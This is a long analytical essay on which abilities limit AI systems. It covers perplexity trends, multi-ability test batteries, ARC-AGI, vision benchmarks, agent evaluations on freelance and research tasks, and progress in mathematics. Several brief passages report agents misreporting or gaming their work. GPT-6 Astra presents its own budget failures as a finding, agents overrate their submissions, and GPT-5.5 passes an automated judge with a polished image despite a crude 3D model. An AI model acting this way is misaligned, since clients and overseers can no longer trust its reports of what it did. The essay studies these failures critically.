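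Epoch AI's index gives some reason for caution, because scores have risen at about the same pace since prediction started improving faster. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026, a gain of 7.8 points in seven months, or a little over 13 a year. The comparison covers only the early part of that faster improvement, because GPT-5.5, from April 2026, still predicted about as well as GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so fourteen months of other improvements added about 21 points.

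Pachocki attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI's help with the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation and suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, two years of research then produced a model called Spud around March 2026, and the company had enough spare computing power to follow it quickly with bigger ones. gw isn't certain but thinks this is the leading explanation. If it is right, the flat years are a better natural experiment than they first appear, because prediction stalled for reasons unrelated to whether better prediction would still have helped.

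Anthropic's recent speed-up may have happened because large-scale reasoning training reached it later than OpenAI, though some observers credit AI coding agents. nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. If the later adoption of reasoning training explains the speed-up, part of the 2026 progress repeats what happened earlier at OpenAI and doesn't require better pretraining to explain it.

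### Objections to the measure

One company's code is a narrow sample of what people know. Pachocki says OpenAI uses it because the company relies on these numbers most, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A developer can also lower log-perplexity on code by training on more code, without making the model better at predicting court judgments or recipes. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers still have to work out.

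Anthropic's curve eases this worry somewhat, because the company measures on its own data and also finds a fall. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so the two curves can be compared in shape but not in height. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief makes the same complaint about comparing laboratories, and Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts people's mistakes well would also get a low score.

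Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, could distort the flat stretch. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company may not have corrected for the change. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's average surprise is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a newer tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will score 910 / 950, or about 0.96. A tokenizer that produces 5% fewer tokens could therefore hide an improvement bigger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the chart may be missing some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the tokenizer can't explain the gaps between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, because all three use the same one.

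Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI scores every model on the same sample, so bad luck in choosing it would affect all the values similarly and would be unlikely to produce a sudden bend. An unusual sample could still produce one if something that changed in 2026, such as the mix of training data, improved scores on that sample in particular.

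The curve is also harder to interpret because the floor is unknown. If the best possible predictor would score 0.6 on OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable surprise. If it would score 0.2, the same fall removed about a fifth. Pachocki expects progress to appear slower near the floor, even as each small gain in prediction brings a larger increase in ability.

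A deeper problem is that nobody forecast which ability would appear at which value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made this point when the chart came out, and Pachocki says much the same in his post. Models improved in many ways between 2022 and 2026 while log-perplexity fell, so every new ability would line up with some value on the chart. Kaplan thinks log-perplexity can forecast a model's general strength after pretraining, but OpenAI could not have used the series in 2023 to predict that models would start to solve open mathematics problems at 0.76 rather than 0.85.

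Strict marking may partly explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many do so because tests give no credit for partial success. In a long Tower of Hanoi solution, for example, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so steady improvement on the individual steps can look like a sudden new ability. Measuring the steps might have made the ability easier to predict. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) have since proposed three scaling laws that use cheaper models' results to predict how often the most expensive model will solve problems. They say this has been explored much less than predicting log-perplexity.

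Computing power is the hardest confounder to remove, because developers who spend more on pretraining usually spend more on everything else. Raschka wants OpenAI's chart redrawn with computing power in place of dates. Some evidence suggests that the computing power used in a single training run isn't the only factor. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is roughly two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Researchers who compared models on 74 multiple-choice tasks also found that log-perplexity predicted how well a model learned from examples in its prompt, regardless of the model's size.

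Neither finding separates the effect of better prediction from that of other improvements in training. A developer could separate them by giving the same reinforcement learning to base models from several points on the curve, for example at 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76. If the weaker predictors stayed far behind however long the training continued, that would show that prediction quality limits reasoning, whereas closing most of the gap would show that it doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to run the test, since they have base models from the whole period.

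## Tests that score abilities separately

A single figure such as log-perplexity or Epoch AI's index can't show which ability is limiting a model. Psychologists score people's vocabulary, memory and spatial skill separately, and since 2025 several groups have tried to do the same with AI systems.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from a century of data showing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of the total score, and scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). By their definition, a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

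| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
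| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 lost no marks for reading and writing and only three for reasoning. It lost 16 on storing and retrieving long-term memories, four of them because it often made facts up. It also lost 16 on tasks with pictures or sound, including all six marks it lost on working memory. It got full marks on the working memory tasks that used text, so a low working memory score can come from poor visual perception.

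The scores are fairly rough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. They also say that weighting the abilities equally is one reasonable choice among others.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores and find that GPT-5 is about twice as far along as GPT-4. If the weakest ability set the limit instead, both models would score zero, and the measure would show no progress over two years. This second rule better fits their own comparison of a mind to an engine, whose worst part limits its power. They acknowledge that a high total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% overall but be unable to store memories, which they say would be a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

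The result of a weakest-part rule also depends on how the abilities are divided. If storing and retrieving memories are merged into one ability, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 for it, or 20%. The plain average of the nine abilities is then 61%, not far from the original 57%, but the harmonic mean jumps from 0% to 46%, even though GPT-5 is the same. If the abilities were kept separate and GPT-5 learned to store memories well enough for half marks, its weakest ability would be speed. A strict weakest-part rule would then imply that the way to general intelligence is to get faster at tasks such as using a mouse.

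In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no comparable total for the models of 2026.

### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough

The score of zero for storage depends partly on what counts as memory. A model can keep last week's conversations in a long context window, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a workaround for missing memory. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting to experience. They also warn that people who mistake contortions for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

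A grader who tested the whole product, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, could reasonably give it credit for recalling things from a file of notes. An address or a grocery list fits on one line of such a file. Other storage tasks, such as remembering what a film looked like, would be harder to pass this way.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott estimate how hard it would be to close each remaining gap in the ten abilities. They distinguish three levels of difficulty: business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of pretrained transformers. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

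They argue mostly from trends. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where it is in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, so the problem looked solvable.

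The argument is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extend. They relied on the hope that general progress would help here too. They also pointed out that AI companies had begun to put serious effort into storage, but that is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

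Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### A list without language

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed another ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
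- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues list memory and reasoning as abilities, but not language, which they divide among different abilities. They place understanding a text or a speaker under perception, choosing words and forming sentences under generation, picking up a new language under learning, and knowing one under memory. If they are right, "language is the bottleneck" is too vague to test until someone says which of these skills is weak. They also count forgetting, the ability to drop outdated or wrong information, as part of memory, and many note-keeping agents are bad at this.

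They propose testing a system in three stages. Testers first give it many tasks that test each faculty, using questions its developers have never seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what share of those people the system beats on each faculty.

Percentiles improve on marks out of ten. GPT-5's scores of 4 for vision and 6 for hearing depend on how hard the tasks were, so they can't show which ability is further behind people's. A percentile can show that, but not how much each ability matters to general intelligence.

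They have so far published profiles only for three imaginary systems. They found good tests of problem solving, perception and knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### ARC-AGI

Another approach is to test one ability as purely as possible. François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system works out something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. An unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape" or "let every shape fall to the bottom", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires words or specialist knowledge.

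The second version, from 2025, uses rules that are harder to combine. *ARC-AGI-3*, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and then reach it. People can solve all the games.

Scores on the third version reward efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a level's score is

(actions a good human player needed / actions the system needed)²

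If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 100 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. A very low total can therefore come from using many more actions than the baseline as well as from failing levels.

The table's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a March 2026 survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. The later scores come from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

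| Model | Date | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Version 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by March 2026 | 93.0 | 68.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 looked like strong evidence of a missing ability, but six months later the best models were playing about as efficiently as good human players. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff read 160 of these two models' games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but formed a wrong idea of how the whole game worked.

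These gains may not all come from better general reasoning. The survey suggests that gains on the earlier versions may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial puzzles of the same kind. The format of the third version was public from March, so developers could have trained on similar games. ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and tied with two rivals. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

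The survey also argued that progress depended as much on computing power as on ideas, because contestants with limited computers were far behind the big companies. That gap has since nearly closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's contest on the second version scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, with open software that runs offline. A network with only 76 million weights, a twentieth the size of GPT-2, reached 36% on the contest's public ranking. A network that small can't hold much language or general knowledge, so solving the puzzles doesn't seem to depend mainly on either.

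### What a player carries from move to move

The third version also provided an unplanned experiment on memory, because models have been run on it in two set-ups. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. In the other, the developer's software keeps the reasoning and summarises old material when the context window fills up. The same model can score very differently in the two set-ups.

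| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 7.8% score, while the 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two pairs come from Faisal.

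The weights are the same in both columns, so the gains of 30 to 48 points come from letting the model remember its earlier reasoning. This also cut the cost of running GPT-6 Astra from $26,000 to about $17,000, because it finished the games in fewer actions. The result is good evidence that memory was limiting these models. It also shows how easily a substitute can be found, because the fix changed the software around the model, using settings any customer can choose. Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings as fair and objects only to software built for the test.

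Memory was still not a strict bottleneck in the standard set-up, because better models made large gains there. OpenAI's scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2%. Some of the gain may come from better note-taking, which is itself a memory skill. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's rules in a compact shorthand it had made up, which presumably helped it lose less information between moves.

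### Trouble with seeing

Some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of visual perception. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that top AI models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each problem instead of the picture, and then outscored most people.

Khoja and Hiscott also describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged the grids in ARC puzzles without changing the logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but the models' scores fell sharply. Models usually get a grid as rows of numbers, so doubling its height and width gives them four times as many numbers to read and puts each square twice as far in the text from the square above it. They conclude that the remaining bottleneck in on-the-spot reasoning is probably perception.

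Both results have other possible explanations. Whoever describes a Raven's problem in words chooses which features of the picture to mention, and noticing those features is part of the reasoning. With the enlarged grids, the model may see every square correctly and then lose track of them, which would be closer to a failure of working memory. The models tested were also from 2025. Current models solve more than 90% of the second version's puzzles, so whatever held the earlier ones back there has mostly gone.

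Newer tests still find weak visual perception in the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, is a set of questions that most people find easy. The researchers collected embarrassing errors that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then grouped the questions into families of four close variants, which gave 544 in all.

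The researchers tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

Rare random errors are enough to explain the fall, as with the Tower of Hanoi. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The fall still matters a good deal in practice, because someone who hands over a job with many steps needs all of them to be right.

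Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols, because more reasoning won't correct a detail the model has misread.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested only vision in *HumanSightBench*. They wrote 2,876 short questions about images, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and kept only those that three people all answered correctly. They also removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models but solved only 65.6%, even though one right answer in three tries was enough. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

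Neither test measures how often models misperceive things in ordinary use, because both sets of researchers selected questions that are hard for models. Su and colleagues dropped questions that had become too easy for current models. Comparing scores across kinds of question is more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling apart things that look nearly alike and 31.7% in the category that includes counting, where all eight models did worst.

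Moravec, the roboticist who thought perception harder for machines than intelligence tests, would not have been surprised.

### From a low score to a bottleneck

Of language, memory and reasoning, the three abilities researchers traditionally named, only memory still gets some of the lowest scores. The other very low scores are for vision, which the traditional list left out. GPT-4 scored zero on puzzles made to measure reasoning, and newer models score close to the maximum, although new tests may reveal gaps again. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

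A low score shows that a system is weak at the tasks on the test, and sometimes not even that, as with the working-memory scores. Su and colleagues say that their results reveal gaps without establishing the causes, and that it would take a training experiment to find out whether more data would close them. Even if that experiment succeeded, it would show only that vision can improve. To show that vision is a bottleneck, the improvement would have to raise performance on other tasks.

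Mathematics is a clear case where vision isn't a bottleneck. The same generation of models that can't reliably count objects in a photograph has proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. People who are blind from birth show that general intelligence doesn't require sight, though they have touch and hearing to learn from. Burnell and colleagues say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they expect each additional one to help somewhat.

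Vision could still limit a system on work presented as images, such as reading engineering drawings or finding a button on a crowded screen. One could check by giving a model the same tasks with images and then with accurate descriptions instead, as in the Raven's comparison. If it did much better with the descriptions, that would mean vision limits the work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect poor visual reasoning to hold back agents in complex digital environments, and agents now do enough of that work for people to see where they fail.

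## What systems at work show

People now give AI systems whole jobs, from designing logos to proving theorems, and many publish what went wrong. The failures they describe are mostly poor judgement and poor checking, which aren't clearly problems of language, memory or reasoning.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in 23 categories such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief and files, along with the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

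An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them think that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, with some overlap. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Many agents couldn't check work that they had to look at or try out, such as a building model or a game. They did better at sound editing, logos and written reports.

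Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These scores are weak evidence about lasting memory. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that the brief and files contained everything an agent needed, and they left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Forgetting everything between projects would not lower a system's score, so a system could score 100% and still be a poor employee.

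Poor checking of their own work is a more likely reason the agents fell short. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their work, so it added a second agent that reviews each submission as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the reviewer approves or the budget runs out. The Center says this improves results, but doesn't report scores with and without the reviewer.

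AI reviewers can accept work that people reject. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right program would have noticed. The Center concludes that checking work well requires operating professional software, which is what agents are worst at.

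### Tasks from a research group

Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index, has tried to automate its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by Epoch's standards for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

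The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Fable 5.1 usually makes a basic chart acceptably the first time, so Hong and colleagues had already dropped that task, and the average covers only tasks that are still hard.

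*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

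Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, so the 17-point gap between them must come from something the index barely measures. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted.

Weak reasoning is an unlikely cause of the token mistake. It takes one or two steps to work out that a run with no room for an answer is no evidence about ability, and models that prove theorems can manage that. GPT-6 Astra never seems to have doubted its result. Burnell and colleagues would count this as a failure of metacognition, which they list separately from reasoning.

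A shortage of new ideas is harder to classify as a problem of language, memory or reasoning. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on a study in which 936 agents each ran a research project. In blind comparisons, their papers scored higher than human papers for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. People had chosen the broad themes, and the agents, left to themselves, mostly made small variations on existing tests.

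### How long a task AI can finish

If AI systems lose track of long jobs, their success should fall as jobs get longer. METR measures this. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, let an AI agent try it, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A simple curve of this kind is

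odds of success = time horizon / human time

An agent with a four-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Real success rates can fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring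 philosophical arguments.

The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

Company records show how well agents do on real work rather than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished tasks for the company's researchers without help.

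| Human time for the task | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |

If the two rows represent tasks of three and six hours, a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to about 17. These two figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data.

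Ramez Naam makes a similar point about the 80% level in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. He blames the gap on tests that a computer can mark, which favour neat tasks over messy ones. At OpenAI, agents' success rates do vary greatly with the kind of work, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

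The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken professionals longer, and perhaps slightly better. The agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours. These results count against the idea that agents fail mainly because they lose track during long jobs. The evidence isn't decisive, because a job that takes a person 20 hours may take an agent only a few steps.

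### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems have done better in mathematics than in any other kind of research. The Algorithmic Bridge lists results from ten days in the summer of 2026. On 23 July Dmitry Rybin announced that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture is false. A week later Philip Marathon announced that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture is also false. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, and that the successful attempts cost under $2,000 each in tokens. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

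Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that new proofs were still arriving quickly in late November, and that Google had begun to produce some too. These results include only successes. A writer on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. If each failure also cost $2,000, a solved problem would cost between $40,000 and $200,000, which is still cheap for a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for ten years. The same writer says that OpenAI had also tried Millennium Prize problems without success. Claude helped to prove one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about three months later.

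A model with fixed weights has to keep whatever it finds out during a proof in its context window or in files. According to Mowshowitz, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. No current context window can hold 17.4 million lines, so nearly all of the proof must have been in files at any given time. For this kind of job, files were a good enough substitute for learning in the weights.

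This substitution is unusually easy in mathematics because a problem's statement contains everything a solver has to be told, a program can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt costs only money.

### Learning on the job

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argued that most of the world is not like that. His argument has five steps:

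1. AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem solver.
2. Being checkable isn't enough. Patel puts models' efficiency at learning from examples, during training, at about a millionth of a person's. Developers therefore need tasks that thousands of copies of a model can attempt from the same starting point. He calls such tasks "grindable". Coding is grindable because every copy can have its own version of the software.
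3. Many important skills aren't grindable. Nobody can found the same company a thousand times, changing one decision each time to see which one mattered. The same is true of winning elections and court cases, where the result may also take months or years to arrive.
4. A system can therefore learn these skills only from a small amount of messy experience, most of which it will get by doing the job.
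5. It has to put what it learns into its weights. A context that keeps growing with every user would become unmanageable, and compressing experience helps a learner to find general patterns.

Patel adds that AI companies waste a lot by not doing this. He estimates that 30–50% of their computing power goes to serving users, and none of that work currently improves the model.

He also gives the opposing argument. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so wasteful training hardly matters if the model learns quickly within a conversation. Models have been getting better at learning this way as their training has broadened. People often need six months in a job before they are useful, but a context window might one day hold six months of experience, and a model could then learn the job without any change to its weights.

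How close a context window is to holding six months of work depends on how much text that work produces. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Spread over 125 working days, that is 8,000 tokens a day, or roughly 6,000 words. A day's important emails and decisions might fit, but the documents a person reads and everything they see on a screen would not. Windows would have to grow a great deal, or the system would have to choose well what to keep, and note-keeping agents still often choose badly.

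The opposing case also depends on skills carrying over from short tasks to long ones. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that performance may fall when a model trained on short contexts works with long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills carry over only to a limited extent, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

Patel's first four steps are stronger than his fifth. They show that a system needs to learn from little experience, but the system could do that in its context window and keep the lessons as notes. The fifth step has to show that notes can't hold what the system learned. Patel's main reason is that people store what they learn in the same connections they think with, which, like other arguments from the brain, is weak evidence about machines.

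The results since June don't settle the disagreement. Mathematics is highly grindable, and the Remote Labor Index gives an agent everything it needs at the start, so neither tests the skills in the third step. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, came closer to testing them in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are getting funding. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Fable 5.2 can plan a business, but how it responds to customers over the year will show whether it can run one.

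Researchers also disagree about how far training carries over. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says that reinforcement learning already produces some general ability. If AI still turns out to matter less than expected, he would suspect that a gap between training environments and the world had persisted and that continual learning hadn't been solved. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a different reason in the same conversation. He thinks models are held back wherever their judgement is worse or they can't check themselves well enough, so people don't become a hundred times more productive just because models write far more code than a person.

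### Operating a computer

Patel's example of a task that can be checked but not practised at scale was computer use, meaning clicking and typing in ordinary programs as a person does. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites and programs for agents to practise on, though in June Patel thought this took too much labour. He also said that pretraining includes much less image and video data than text, and that video fills the context window quickly.

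Progress had been slow through early 2026. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated the screen. Early in 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked an agent to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. It moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole job by the end of the year.

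The example no longer holds so well. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. In November Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the next version of the test, according to TecAdmin, though scores on different versions aren't directly comparable.

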